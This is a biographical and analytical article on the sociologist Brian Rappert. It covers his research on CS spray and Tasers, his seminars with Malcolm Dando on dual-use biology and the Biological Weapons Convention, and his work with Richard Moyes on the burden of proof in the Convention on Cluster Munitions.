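# Brian Rappert: sociologist of science, weapons and secrecy at the University of Exeter

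## Training, early posts and the study of non-lethal weapons, to 2003

Brian Rappert is a sociologist at the University of Exeter who studies how people judge, control and conceal weapons and risky scientific research. Since the late 1990s he has also worked with some campaigners who try to restrict such weapons. Engineers can measure a weapon's output and doctors can describe the wounds, but neither can settle alone how much injury is acceptable, whose account of an injury counts, or who must provide the evidence. People settle these questions by arguing in committees, courts and newspapers, and sociologists can study those arguments.

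His field is science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make, judge and use scientific knowledge and technologies. Throughout his work he relies on one of its ideas, that interested parties settle, partly by argument, what a technology does and whether it is acceptable. Chemicals and electric currents still have effects of their own, and an irritant spray will hurt however officials class it. But whether they class it as a drug, a chemical weapon or police equipment decides which tests they ask for, and therefore which injuries anyone finds out about.

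The University of Exeter's *Professor Brian Rappert* page lists his publications back to 1995 but names no degree, and his doctorate and the university that awarded it remain unconfirmed. In *The Uses of Relevance*, Rappert (1999) gave his address as the Science and Technology Studies Unit at the University of York, and he was still there in 2001. By early 2002 he had moved to the School of Sociology and Social Policy at Nottingham, where he was a research fellow before leaving for Exeter in 2003.

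### Spin-offs, research users and claims about the future

His earliest papers deal with plant variety protection, biotechnology patents and the accountability of researchers. He then studied university spin-offs, companies that grow out of academic research, with David Charles and Andrew Webster, a colleague at York. In *Making Sense of Diversity and Reluctance* (1999), they traced how knowledge moved between universities and spin-offs in three sectors, and what changed when someone came to own it. They concluded that some of the worst friction came from misconceptions about what intellectual property rights were worth.

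Social scientists were under similar pressure to be useful. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the largest British funder of social research, had begun to stress the needs of "users", a term that covered industry, charities and government. For *Users and Social Science Research*, Rappert (1997) sent a questionnaire to researchers on 150 projects that the council considered relevant to business, and 60 replied. Of those, 37 reported a significant recent change in who their users were or how involved they were. Among the 43 who had collaborated with people outside universities, 37 said it was difficult to meet their needs, often because different users wanted different things or had not worked out at the start what they wanted. Rappert complained that senior management tended to be favoured in practice, although trade unions and consumers also had a claim. His respondents were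 mostly senior academics who were good at winning grants, and he called the findings indicative rather than representative. But he had identified a problem he would soon face himself, that of serving an outside group while still questioning its assumptions.

In 2000 he, Webster and Nik Brown published *Contested Futures*, a collection of essays on how people talk about the technological future. They proposed studying forecasts instead of making them, and argued that people use forecasts in the present to win support or to close off alternatives. They give the example of a *Newsweek* preview of the twenty-first century, full of gene therapy, self-driving cars and transplanted pigs' hearts, which left readers wondering only how fast it would all arrive. Scientists who announce a "breakthrough" do something similar, since they make claims about a future that others still have to build. The editors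 took no position on which forecasts were right, and Rappert took the same approach in some of his work on weapons.

### CS spray in England and Wales

Non-lethal weapons, also called "less lethal", are designed to incapacitate with little risk of death. They include incapacitant sprays, stun guns and Tasers. The United Nations' principles on police use of force encourage governments to develop new ones that are "carefully evaluated and controlled", but do not specify what that means. In *Health and Safety in Policing*, a paper written in early 2002, Rappert examined how one such weapon had been evaluated and controlled in one country.

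CS is the irritant in what most people call tear gas. In 1995 the Home Office, on the advice of its Police Scientific Development Branch, chose a hand-held spray containing 5 per cent CS dissolved in methyl isobutyl ketone (MIBK). The French Gendarmerie had used the same formulation since the late 1980s, and officials took that as a sign of safety, although the Gendarmerie had never systematically monitored the effects. Injuries to British officers halted early tests. Trials with about 4,000 officers in 16 forces still began in March 1996, and the Home Office approved the spray that August, a month before the trials ended. Michael Howard, then Home Secretary, said it presented "no serious risk to health". In 1998 Alun Michael, a minister under Howard's successor, went further and compared the level of testing to that required for a new pharmaceutical drug.

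That comparison went back to the Himsworth Committee, which the government set up after police used CS smoke in Derry in 1969. In 1971 the committee recommended that officials treat such agents more like drugs than like weapons and that scientists publish the relevant research straight away. Rappert used these recommendations as his yardstick. Following John Abraham, a sociologist of drug regulation, he asked whether regulators had met their own declared standards, without accusing anyone of dishonesty or bad faith. In 2000 and 2001 he conducted 34 interviews, with toxicologists, injured officers, lawyers, police trainers and a manufacturer among others, and collected documents that were nominally public but hard to obtain.

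The scientific assessment before the trials was slight. Porton Down, the government's chemical defence laboratory, gave an opinion on the likely toxicity of CS and MIBK together without doing formal research. The Department of Health advised on MIBK from standard reference books. Porton Down had also reviewed the toxicology of CS in 1994, but for aerosols. Rappert stresses this limitation because an aerosol spreads mainly fine airborne particles, whereas the police device squirts liquid that lands on the skin and stays there. By the figures he cites, the device's higher concentration and larger burst gave the person sprayed 25 times as much irritant as an American spray would.

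In July 1996, the month before approval, Porton Down scientists compared the solvent MIBK with methylene chloride, which the British military used in its CS canisters. They concluded that methylene chloride posed a "significantly reduced risk" and strongly recommended it for future trials, although their 1994 review had mentioned a belief that it was too hazardous for civilians. Press reports later said that the Department of Health had overruled them and that Howard knew nothing of the review. A further Porton Down review in 1997 excluded MIBK on toxicological grounds. The Home Office called this review a "theoretical" exercise, which made Rappert wonder why it had been commissioned.

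Under persistent criticism, the Department of Health referred the spray to its expert committees on toxicity, mutagenicity and carcinogenicity in October 1998. They reported almost a year later that "the available data did not, in general, raise concerns". They also said that nobody had comprehensively investigated the spray's effects on humans or systematically followed up the people sprayed, and that data on CS dissolved in MIBK were sparse. They added that their conclusions assumed officers were following the guidelines. The Home Office welcomed the report as support for its position. The committees had not analysed either of the Porton Down solvent studies, and the follow-up research they suggested had still not appeared by early 2002.

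Because so little was known about the spray beforehand, it was important to monitor its effects on the street. The official evaluators of the trials found the risk of injury relatively acceptable, but 78 per cent of officers had suffered some contamination from police spray. The evaluators did not track how long effects lasted or whether any came on late, although earlier training sessions had produced symptoms that began about six hours after exposure. Researchers for the Channel 4 programme *Dispatches* interviewed 34 people sprayed during the trials and found that only two had recovered within 15 minutes. Two-thirds reported blistering and breathing difficulties three days later. The Police Complaints Authority reviewed a sample of complaints and found that officers had sprayed from less than a metre away in 30 per cent of cases, which raises the risk of eye damage. Training also made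 problems harder to detect. Recruits walked over ground sprayed with a weaker solution in the other solvent, which was safer for them but made senior police less likely to notice a problem with the spray used on the street.

Some of this evidence is weak. Thirty-four interviewees are few, the civil liberties group Liberty co-published the television research, and a file of complaints will over-represent the sprayings that went wrong. Rappert does establish that ministers claimed drug-like testing that had not happened, and that nobody was collecting the information that could have shown whether they were right. The expert committees' own caveats support him on this. He does not establish that CS spray did widespread harm. He compares the affair with the government's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, when officials took the lack of immediate and severe harm as an indication of safety.

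The drug standard was also open to interpretation. In April 2001 Sussex police, who had refused CS, began trials of PAVA, a synthetic pepper spray that had passed numerous tests carried out on Porton Down's advice. The Home Office withheld its approval, and the two sides argued over what regulating something "akin" to a drug involved.

Rappert proposed shifting the burden of proof to manufacturers, who would have to make the initial case for safety under a strict licensing system. Regulators would publish their evidence and criteria, and would keep tracking injuries after approval, as they do with medicines. He stressed publication and monitoring because he knew from studies of the drug industry that a licence alone guarantees little.

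### Electroshock weapons and the "non-lethal" label

The CS paper leaves out the comparison that matters most to police officers, which is between the spray and the baton or, in many countries, the gun that an officer without a spray may use instead. *Moralizing Violence* deals with that comparison directly, for stun guns and for Tasers, which fire probes connected by wires to a power source. Rappert drafted this paper at York in 2001, and the journal *Science as Culture* published it in 2004 under a longer title. Much of his material came from his work inside an Amnesty International group in Britain, which he had belonged to since 1997 and which campaigned against exports of police and military equipment to countries likely to use it for human rights violations.

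Police and manufacturers made a serious case that, since violence will occur and officers have to respond to it, a shock is better than a bullet or a broken skull. Sergeant Darren Laur of the police in Victoria, Canada, reported that officers there had subdued fourteen suicidal or violent people with Tasers, and that in many of these cases showing the weapon and giving a warning had been enough. Two studies of incidents in Los Angeles attributed the deaths that followed Taser use to drugs or other weapons. Rick Smith, president of the company that became TASER International, promised that with such weapons "no one dies" and that medical costs were zero.

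Rappert replies that the evidence did not justify this much certainty. Terrence Allen, a forensic pathologist who had worked in Los Angeles, disputed the findings on deaths. Allen thought that drug use or heart disease might make a shock more dangerous, so finding cocaine in a body did not rule out the Taser as a cause of death. He also described police officers pressing him during an autopsy to attribute a death to drowning. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had assessed a five-watt Taser in 1976. By 2001 the company was selling a 26-watt model, which it advertised as a great advance in stopping power but no more dangerous than before.

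He also examined a medical review that TASER International had commissioned before a planned British police trial. The two hospital consultants who wrote it found research suggesting a danger to people with pacemakers. The company's consultant told them he could not reproduce the result, and they concluded that the risk was "quite small". One of the two authors admitted to Rappert that he was no expert on the point and had not known how to treat the competing claims.

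Rappert developed the argument underlying the dispute over injuries at book length in *Non-Lethal Weapons as Legitimizing Forces?* (2003). He argued that when a police force or army chooses a weapon designed to spare life, it shows something about its own intentions as well as about the weapon. The label "non-lethal" therefore makes force easier to justify, sometimes before anyone has asked what happened in a particular encounter. If officers and the public believe that a weapon does no lasting harm, they have less reason to object when somebody uses it early, or on a person who poses little threat.

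Rappert used the jails of Maricopa County, Arizona, as a test case. In 1994 Sheriff Joe Arpaio's office issued stun guns and pepper spray to every detention officer, to be used early and fairly often, even on inmates who resisted only passively. Criminologists at Arizona State University evaluated the scheme and reported that officers had come to see the weapons as an integral tool. Rappert re-examined their data. At the start, 83.1 per cent of officers expected the weapons to reduce injuries to staff, and the figure hardly changed afterwards, so their view seems to have rested more on faith than on experience. The evaluators had collected little data on injuries. They took the absence of any rise in formal grievances as evidence against abuse, yet inmates at the central intake facility had filed only one grievance in three years, despite numerous injuries and allegations there.

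Two consultants to the US Department of Justice came to a very different view. Rappert obtained the first report, by Eugene Miller, through a freedom of information request. Miller found a pattern of excessive force in understaffed jails where young, inexperienced officers felt threatened, and thought the weapons were being used to make up for the lack of staff. The sheriff's office disputed his facts and maintained that injuries were falling. The department appointed George Sullivan to conduct a second review, and he also found much of the force unnecessary and unprovoked. In October 1997 the county settled and agreed to restrict the weapons.

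Miller's remark about staffing is more central to the dispute than anything about voltage. A Taser used instead of a gun probably saves lives, but a stun gun used instead of a second officer, or ten minutes of talking, causes an avoidable injury. Proponents nearly always compared the weapons with guns. Rappert questioned whether that was reasonable but, like almost everyone else, he had no figures on how often they replaced guns and how often they replaced staff or talking.

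Rappert therefore proposed that critics ask what would have to be true for a Taser to work as advertised, and whether anybody is in a position to know, rather than whether it is safe. The medical assessments would have to be sound, officers would have to keep to their training and the rules, and supervisors would have to record injuries and take complaints seriously. A failure in any of these undermines the claim that the weapon is harmless, whatever the laboratory tests show. The same question applies to CS spray. The drawback is that this approach seems to make it difficult to avoid taking sides. Rappert says he will not adjudicate between the accounts of what happened in Maricopa, yet he is far harder on the Arizona academics than on the government's consultants.

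Rappert thought Amnesty had made things harder for itself. It had documented torture or ill-treatment with electroshock devices in 70 countries, and it wanted governments to suspend the weapons until a rigorous, independent inquiry had established their effects. Rappert doubted that any inquiry could produce such definite facts, because so much depended on the victim, the device and the setting. He suggested that campaigners admit the weapons' benefits more openly while pressing on the conditions those benefits depended on. He had already watched Amnesty members debate whether to call for bans or reviews. The members knew that a review was less likely to catch the public's imagination, and a demand to inspect a jail's grievance procedures is even harder to campaign on.

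## Exeter, biological weapons and the seminars with Malcolm Dando, 2003 to 2014

Rappert joined Exeter in 2003 and, alongside his work on cluster munitions, spent much of the next decade on biology. In late 2006 he was a Reader there, roughly equivalent to an associate professor. He later became Professor of Science, Technology and Public Affairs, though the University of Exeter staff page gives no year for the promotion. The university's *Enhancing International Disarmament*, an impact case study written for the 2014 national research assessment, lists his research funding. The ESRC paid £103,000 for a project on biological weapons and "the silencing of science" from 2004 to 2006. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, then gave £397,000 to three projects between 2006 and 2009, and Rappert's share of a Wellcome Trust award for 2009 to 2014 was £129,000. In 2013 two research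 councils and Dstl, the defence laboratory that runs Porton Down, funded a £215,000 study of why some security concerns form and others do not.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. As Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues explain in *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (2021), it allows them to hold microbes and toxins for protective or peaceful purposes. Whether a culture is lawful can therefore depend on its purpose. Dual-use research raises a related difficulty, because scientists do it for beneficial ends but others could use the results to cause harm. Before 2001, policy mostly concerned access to dangerous organisms. After the anthrax letters of that year, American officials and scientists began to ask whether some results should stay unpublished, and in 2003 a US National Academies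 committee proposed that reviewers vet certain "experiments of concern" in advance. The BWC's members devoted their 2005 meetings to codes of conduct for scientists.

### How the seminars worked

Malcolm Dando, a specialist in biological weapons at the University of Bradford, became Rappert's main partner in this work. Their interviews in 2002 and 2003 suggested that few British academic biologists had thought about misuse. A questionnaire might therefore have confused biologists, and Rappert and Dando also feared that scientists would take the questions as a threat. The two decided to get scientists talking to one another instead.

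Rappert and Dando contacted 85 departments in 75 universities and asked for a slot in their regular research seminar series. *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert, 2005) reports that this led to 25 seminars between October 2004 and May 2005, all but one of them in the UK. Audiences averaged 25 people and often included students as well as staff. Because departments expected staff to attend whatever the topic, the seminars reached people who would not have chosen an event on biological weapons. However, many of them said nothing in a group that size.

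Each session lasted about an hour and rarely got past ten slides, most of which set out a case or a policy proposal and ended with a question. Every session included the case of Australian researchers who were working on a contraceptive for mice and unexpectedly made the mousepox virus more lethal. They published the result in 2001, and security analysts worried about what others might do with it. Rappert and Dando asked participants whether the result should have appeared in a scientific journal, whether one of the researchers should have discussed it with *New Scientist*, and whether the researchers should have done the experiment at all if they had foreseen the danger. Later slides had questions about a national committee to oversee such work and about codes of conduct.

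Dando and Rappert had planned to find the point where biologists would start to worry. Early seminars moved from the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, which they expected few people to oppose, to the attempt to recreate the 1918 influenza virus, which they considered an extreme case. But participants kept replying that science was inevitable. They reasoned that if one laboratory held back, another would do the work and everyone in the field would soon know about it, so it made little difference which experiment was being discussed.

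They dropped those slides and began to question whether research was inevitable. They added a slide on the growth of American biodefence spending, hoping somebody would point out that governments choose which science gets done, but nobody did. When they made the point themselves, by comparing the limited funds for many tropical diseases with the money for likely weapon agents, the conversation tended to stop. It went better when they first asked people to explain why research was inevitable, waited until somebody mentioned funding, and only then asked how funding decisions fitted with inevitability. They also learned to set two common claims against each other: that findings spread whatever anyone does, and that publication is harmless because a paper gives too little detail to repeat the work. If participants made only one of these claims, the moderators could raise the other.

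Dando and Rappert used the seminars both for research and to persuade scientists to take misuse seriously. They taped and transcribed the sessions, then analysed the transcripts independently. They said they tried to stay neutral on the questions while challenging everyone's assumptions, but they were already making an argument when they showed a slide comparing tropical diseases with weapon agents, and the objections they counted were partly responses to their own prodding.

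### What the scientists said

The firmest finding was that few participants knew of the mousepox case. When Dando and Rappert began asking audiences directly, they very rarely found that more than 10 per cent had heard of it. Participants almost never mentioned the BWC, and rarely understood it when they did. Most of those who spoke opposed restrictions on experiments or publication. Besides inevitability, the most common objections were that nobody could judge future uses objectively, that people with bad intentions would evade any system, and that British biology was already overregulated. Scientists also said they had to publish to win grants.

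Other conclusions are less secure. Dando and Rappert wrote that few participants regarded biological weapons as a substantial threat, but they had never asked this directly. They inferred it largely from how little participants said about the threat, though the moderators had filled the hour with questions about experiments and journals. The 25 departments had also agreed to take part, so they can't be taken as representative of British biology as a whole.

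*In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, a paper Rappert, Chevrier and Dando wrote for the treaty's 2006 review conference, describes one late seminar where the audience, mostly first-year biology students, instead leaned towards limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. The moderators had designed their questions to challenge sceptical professionals, so many of the questions no longer worked. This was only one group, and students may have been more willing to follow the speakers' lead. But their response suggests that scientists develop some of their resistance to such measures during their careers, in which case lack of information does not fully explain it.

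In 2005 and 2006 Rappert and Dando took the seminars abroad. They expected Dutch scientists to be less hostile to oversight, Americans to be more worried about bioterrorism, and South Africans to be more doubtful that the subject deserved money. The Dutch academy of sciences endorsed the project, but they managed only four of the eight seminars they had planned in the Netherlands, probably because departments saw little relevance in the topic. In South Africa Chandré Gould, who had studied the country's former weapons programme, used her contacts to arrange seven in two weeks, with 249 participants. Rappert and colleagues found that scientists in all these countries were generally unaware of the BWC's prohibitions.

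By the time of the impact case study, more than 3,000 scientists in some 16 countries had taken part in over 130 workshops. The case study describes the workshops as joint work with Dando. A University of Exeter web page attributes them to Rappert's "instigation" and leaves Dando out.

### Codes of conduct and the books

Rappert wrote about codes before the first seminar, in *Towards a Life Sciences Code* (2004). A code of conduct is a written statement of what a profession expects of its members, but people used "code" for several kinds of document. Dando and Rappert distinguished codes of ethics, which advise, from codes of conduct, which guide, and codes of practice, which regulate. The distinction matters because a biologist may accept advice to think about misuse but refuse to let a committee stop an experiment.

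The seminars made them cautious about all three. They came to see education as a prerequisite for any code, because a code cannot guide people on a problem they have never heard of. They also thought a code that governments wrote without practising scientists would work less well. The BWC's members took a similarly modest view in December 2005, agreeing that voluntary codes could help alongside national laws and raise awareness of the treaty. On this view, getting scientists to discuss a code may do as much good as the finished text. The Netherlands did produce a code, and according to the case study, the Dutch working group's 2008 report credited Rappert with helping to raise awareness and providing a framework for understanding codes.

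He turned the seminars into a book, *Biotechnology, Security and the Search for Limits: An Inquiry into Research and Methods* (2007). Its chapters deal with the dilemmas of dual-use research and then with the moderators' own problems, under headings such as "Learning to Respond" and "Neutrality and Bias", so the search for limits applies to the inquiry as well as to biology. He later cited the book to argue that scientists defend openness as the normal state of research, but in practice often negotiate over what to share and hold things back, not least for commercial reasons. This bears on almost every objection he had heard, because security controls would add to existing restrictions, and the question is which restrictions are justified.

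Four edited volumes widened the discussion beyond the seminars. *A Web of Prevention* (2007), edited with Caitríona McLeish, took its title from the idea that preventing biological weapons requires many overlapping measures, from treaties and export controls to the education of scientists. Rappert's chapter was on education, while Elisa Harris argued for oversight by independent reviewers with both scientific and security expertise. *Biosecurity* (2009), edited with Gould, compared countries and showed that some adopted the American notion of "experiments of concern" while others rejected or ignored it. In *Education and Ethics in the Life Sciences* (2010), Rappert collected accounts of teaching the subject in different countries, including a chapter on the obstacles in Japan. *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), edited with the philosopher Michael Selgelid, extended the idea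 of dual use to ethics itself. It also includes close studies of single controversies, such as Nancy Connell's chapter on a disputed tuberculosis experiment.

### Did the work change the treaty?

Exeter gives two different accounts of Rappert's influence on the BWC. Its web page says that in December 2011 the members agreed a five-year plan "which references Professor Rappert's work". The impact case study says that a working paper by 12 states referred to his contribution, and that this paper "laid a basis" for the plan. Much of the wording is otherwise the same, so the web page probably confuses the plan with the working paper. Its claim that the plan itself refers to his work remains unconfirmed.

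Australia, Japan, Kenya, the United States and eight other countries submitted the United Nations paper, *Possible approaches to education and awareness-raising among life scientists*, to the 2011 review conference. Its main text credits "specialists" from Bradford and Exeter and names Rappert only in a footnote, as editor of the 2010 volume. The case study also quotes an April 2011 submission by Australia, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland as praising his contribution to "a stimulation of debate and reflection among researchers". The later United Nations paper uses almost the same words to describe the aim of those four countries' activities, in which the Bradford and Exeter specialists had taken part. This wording seems to credit a joint effort more than Rappert alone.

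The annex has better evidence of influence. Australian researchers ran four pilot seminars in 2009 based on the Bradford and Exeter programme. In Sweden, experts from the two universities held seminars at three institutions that year, and an informal network formed to develop a national approach to teaching the subject. But Canada, Japan, Kenya and Pakistan describe work with Bradford.

The idea of educating scientists also predates Rappert. In 1996 the BWC's members noted the importance of covering the treaty in textbooks and courses, and they had used similar language at earlier review conferences. They urged it again in December 2006, according to IDSA's *Building a BTWC Education Module for Life Scientists*. Rappert and his co-authors had asked that year's conference to devote a later meeting to education, and the members did discuss it in 2008, but several governments already wanted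 such a meeting. Dando and Rappert supplied evidence that the earlier calls had not worked, and a format that other people could copy. This did contribute to the 2011 papers, but less than the web page suggests.

### Why so little research was "of concern"

Rappert (2014), in *Why has not there been more research of concern?*, gives reasons to doubt that scientists would stop more research if they knew more about misuse. Journals, funders and governments had by then spent a decade building procedures to weigh the risks of dual-use research against its benefits, and these had flagged almost no research. The Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, flagged 28 and rejected none on security grounds. The Wellcome Trust flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014, and turned both down on scientific merit. The US National Institutes of Health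 counted 785 projects involving high-consequence pathogens or toxins in 2012, and officials classed ten as "of concern".

In late 2011 a US advisory board recommended withholding details from two papers on H5N1 bird flu. This is the best-known exception, but it hardly counts because the board had reversed itself by the end of March 2012, by a vote of 12 to 6 on the more disputed paper.

Low awareness may be part of the explanation, since the procedures often relied on researchers to flag their own work. But Rappert puts more weight on how the reviews worked. Reviewers looked at one paper or proposal at a time, although earlier work had usually pointed the same way and funders had long since chosen the line of research. They had to estimate, without an agreed method, what unknown people might someday do with a result. They also generally took the benefits of research for granted while asking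 for evidence of the risks. This in effect put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to restrict publication, much as it had fallen on critics of CS spray. Few organisations published the outcomes of their reviews, so nobody could learn much from them.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that very little biology is dangerous enough to restrict. Rappert does not say how many cases a good system would find, so he cannot rule this out. He does have some evidence that scientists had concerns the formal reviews missed. In an American survey, nearly one in six life scientists said they had changed their work in some way because of worries about bioterrorism, though only 16 per cent of those approached completed the survey.

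He proposes precaution as an alternative, meaning a way of deliberating rather than a rule for banning things. Reviewers would state their starting assumptions, consider whole programmes of research, and involve the public, whom policymakers had mostly treated as a source of misunderstanding. This would improve the discussion, but editors would still have to decide whether to print disputed papers.

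### The case against educating scientists

Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, think policy on dual-use research misjudges where the danger lies. They write about synthetic biology and do not single out the seminars, but their argument applies to the seminars too. Making a weapon takes practical skill, which people learn by working alongside others, and an organisation able to carry the work through many stages, and a published paper supplies neither. Drawing on Rappert's own earlier work on weapons, they add that nobody can sort knowledge into safe and dangerous without looking at its context. Yet his seminars opened with the question of whether a single published experiment should have appeared. The biologists who replied that papers are hard to replicate, or that terrorists had easier methods, were making part of the same argument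 as the 2014 paper, so it seems unfair to put their scepticism down to ignorance alone.

Rappert conceded much of this in his 2014 article, where he also stressed practical skill and criticised the focus on single experiments. Husbands (2014), who worked at the US National Academy of Sciences, offers a different defence of education in *Responsibilities or Requirements*. Husbands treats misuse as one part of responsible conduct, alongside research integrity, so that scientists have a professional reason to consider it as well as a legal one. This defence does not depend on showing that terrorists read journals. If skill matters more than papers, the scientists who have that skill matter more too. This is a good argument for teaching them about the BWC and what states have done with biology, but a much weaker one for asking them to predict the misuse of individual results.

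The teaching has spread slowly. In 2011 the 12 states reported that course designers either thought the topic unimportant or said they had no room for it. The BWC's next review conference, in 2016, again noted the value of training and voluntary codes. The Indian defence think tank IDSA (2024) was still quoting a 2007 American call to raise awareness. *Biorisk governance*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, sets out seven approaches to biosecurity education but finds that awareness is still generally lacking and courses often overlook the subject. In 2025 and 2026, dual-use education therefore seems to have wide official support but no secure place in the ordinary biology degree.

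## Cluster munitions, Richard Moyes and the control of new weapons, 2005 to 2019

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in flight and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Armies developed them to attack airfields and columns of vehicles. The weapons also hit any civilians in the area, and submunitions that fail to explode can kill people for years afterwards. British forces used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. In 2005, while still running his seminars for biologists, Rappert examined how the government had concluded that using them was lawful.

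International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how armies may fight. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the direct military advantage. Anyone applying the rule therefore needs an estimate of both.

### What British ministers had weighed

In *Out of Balance*, Rappert (2005) looked for the government's estimate of the harm. The campaign group Landmine Action published the report, and its policy and research manager, Richard Moyes, edited it. Rappert searched the parliamentary record from 1990 onwards for references to cluster bombs, munitions and weapons, found more than 900 entries and sorted them by theme.

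In April 2003 the Defence Secretary, Geoff Hoon, told MPs he was "confident that the right balance has been struck". Three months later an MP asked what reviews his department had made of civilian casualties from unexploded submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister, replied that it had made none. Ministers had quoted a NATO figure of 22 civilians killed in Kosovo, while the UN's mine action centre there counted 54 dead by the end of 2001. British troops cleared about 5,800 submunitions in southern Iraq but kept no breakdown by type or country of origin, so the government could not say how many were its own.

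Ministers were more confident about reliability. They repeatedly said that about 5 per cent of the bomblets in the RAF's main cluster bomb failed to explode, a figure that came largely from manufacturers' tests. But the government's own records showed a higher rate for an earlier version used in the Falklands in 1982. British forces dropped 106 or 107 of those bombs, each holding 147 bomblets, and clearance teams later found 1,492 unexploded bomblets, a failure rate of at least 9.5 per cent. The Commons Defence Committee thought the rate in Kosovo was between 8 and 12 per cent. The RAF dropped 531 of the bombs in that campaign, or about 78,000 bomblets, so a 5 per cent failure rate would have left about 3,900 live bomblets on the ground, and a 12 per cent rate about 9,400. In early 2005 the government told other states that the failure rate was "unacceptably high", but planned to keep the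 bomb until the end of the decade.

Lawyers disagreed about how far ahead a commander must look. The British barrister Christopher Greenwood argued in 2002 that only the danger during an attack and in the hours after it should count, because nobody could predict when civilians would return or who would clear the ground. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replied that armies now had enough experience to foresee the longer-term danger. Rappert noticed that Greenwood's view perversely allowed a government that never studied the after-effects to call them unforeseeable and leave them out.

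Ministers argued for keeping the weapons. Ingram said that without them British forces would need more single bombs or shells to cover the same area, and that some of those would go astray. Hoon said he would be failing in his duty if he denied troops the best weapon available. Rappert answered that neither had produced any analysis, and cited evidence from Laos and elsewhere that people have fewer accidents with large unexploded bombs than with small ones. This is a fair reply about the years after a war, but it doesn't settle whether Ingram was right about the risk during an attack.

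Rappert's method also had a limit, since parliamentary answers show what ministers said in public but little of what their officials did. Moyes (2007), in *UXO and proportionality assessments*, reported that the Ministry of Defence had told Landmine Action it already allowed for unexploded munitions when assessing attacks. Officials had therefore not ignored the problem altogether, but they had no casualty studies of their own to use, and the failure rates they quoted were doubtful.

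### How a weapon comes to count as inhumane

Rappert took up the general problem in his 2006 book, *Controlling the Weapons of War: Politics, Persuasion and the Prohibition of Inhumanity*. As the subtitle suggests, he thinks somebody has to persuade governments that a weapon is inhumane.

The history of cluster munitions supports him. Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012), in *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, point out that diplomats who wanted controls in the 1970s complained mainly about the wounds that fragments caused to soldiers. By 2008 this complaint had almost disappeared, although the weapons still produced fragments, and campaigners objected instead that they injured civilians. Familiarity also affects which weapons people object to. Few people object to conventional explosives for tearing their victims' flesh, while an unusual weapon can cause an outcry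 even if it kills far fewer people.

Better data cannot remove this element of judgement. In the 1990s the ICRC's SIrUS project tried to establish which weapons cause unnecessary suffering, and Rappert and colleagues think it arguably expected too much of data. Campaigners for a ban therefore have to decide what kind of harm to object to and who should have to prove it.

### Reversing the burden of proof

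In 2005 Rappert asked only for a moratorium, which Landmine Action had wanted since 2000. But he had noticed that ministers who had no figures of their own kept demanding better ones from their critics. In 2006 he and Moyes wrote a second report for Landmine Action, *Failure to Protect*, and developed a way to demand the evidence from ministers instead.

They began by explaining why a ban is so hard to win under international humanitarian law. Commanders judge proportionality attack by attack, so a weapon stays lawful unless someone shows it would do excessive harm in practically every situation where an army might use it. By 2009 there were more than 210 types of cluster munition, and a government could always describe a case, such as tanks in an empty desert, where civilians would be safe. To prove excessive harm, critics would also need records that armies had not kept.

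Rappert and Moyes argued that decades of civilian casualties justified presuming that all cluster munitions were unacceptable. Negotiators would first agree a definition covering every munition that scatters explosive submunitions. A government that wanted to keep a particular model would then have to justify an exception with evidence, or the ban would apply to that model too.

Campaigners soon had a chance to try this. In the summer of 2006 Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last three days of the war. That November the members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway then started separate talks, known as the Oslo Process. In February 2007, 46 states pledged to ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

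The phrase could have meant that some cluster munitions were acceptable. Disarmament Insight's *When is it acceptable to harm civilians* (2007) records the campaigners' reply that all of them caused unacceptable harm and that any government that disagreed had to prove its case. Early in the talks, states adopted a wide definition as a basis for discussion, then argued about what to exclude.

One proposed exception was for submunitions that destroy themselves if they fail to explode on impact. Supporters of the M85, a modern Israeli type, claimed that only 1 per cent failed. Norwegian People's Aid, working with Norway's defence research establishment, studied the M85s left in Lebanon and put the figure at around 10 per cent. Rappert and colleagues say this study helped policymakers decide against the exception. It had this effect because the M85's defenders had to justify an exception and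 had lost their main evidence for one. If the negotiators had instead been debating whether to restrict the M85, its defenders could have disputed the study's method and waited for more research.

### The definition in Article 2

In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. The definition excludes munitions that dispense flares or smoke, those made only for air defence and those designed to produce electrical or electronic effects. Any other munition that releases such submunitions is banned unless it contains fewer than ten of them and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

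*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009) describes the French Ogre shell, which scatters 63 submunitions of 244 grams each over at least 10,000 square metres. The submunitions have a self-destruct mechanism, so a treaty concerned only with failure rates might have allowed them. Under Article 2, the shell is banned because its submunitions are too many and too light, however well the mechanism works. France withdrew it from service in connection with signing the treaty. Germany's SMArt 155 shell, which carries two heavy submunitions with sensors that search for a vehicle, is allowed.

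Docherty (2009), in *Breaking New Ground*, credits the cumulative tests with widening the ban. But negotiators chose the limits of ten submunitions and four kilograms pragmatically, based on current technology, and had little data on how many civilians sensor-guided submunitions harm. Some governments therefore obtained an exception without the field evidence that the burden-of-proof argument seems to require.

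Article 2 says that the five features are there to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. In 2010 Rappert and Moyes used this wording to argue that a weapon might have all five features and still fail to avoid those effects and risks. They wanted members to rule out borderline weapons until somebody produced reasonable evidence for allowing them, and to review permitted weapons after use in combat.

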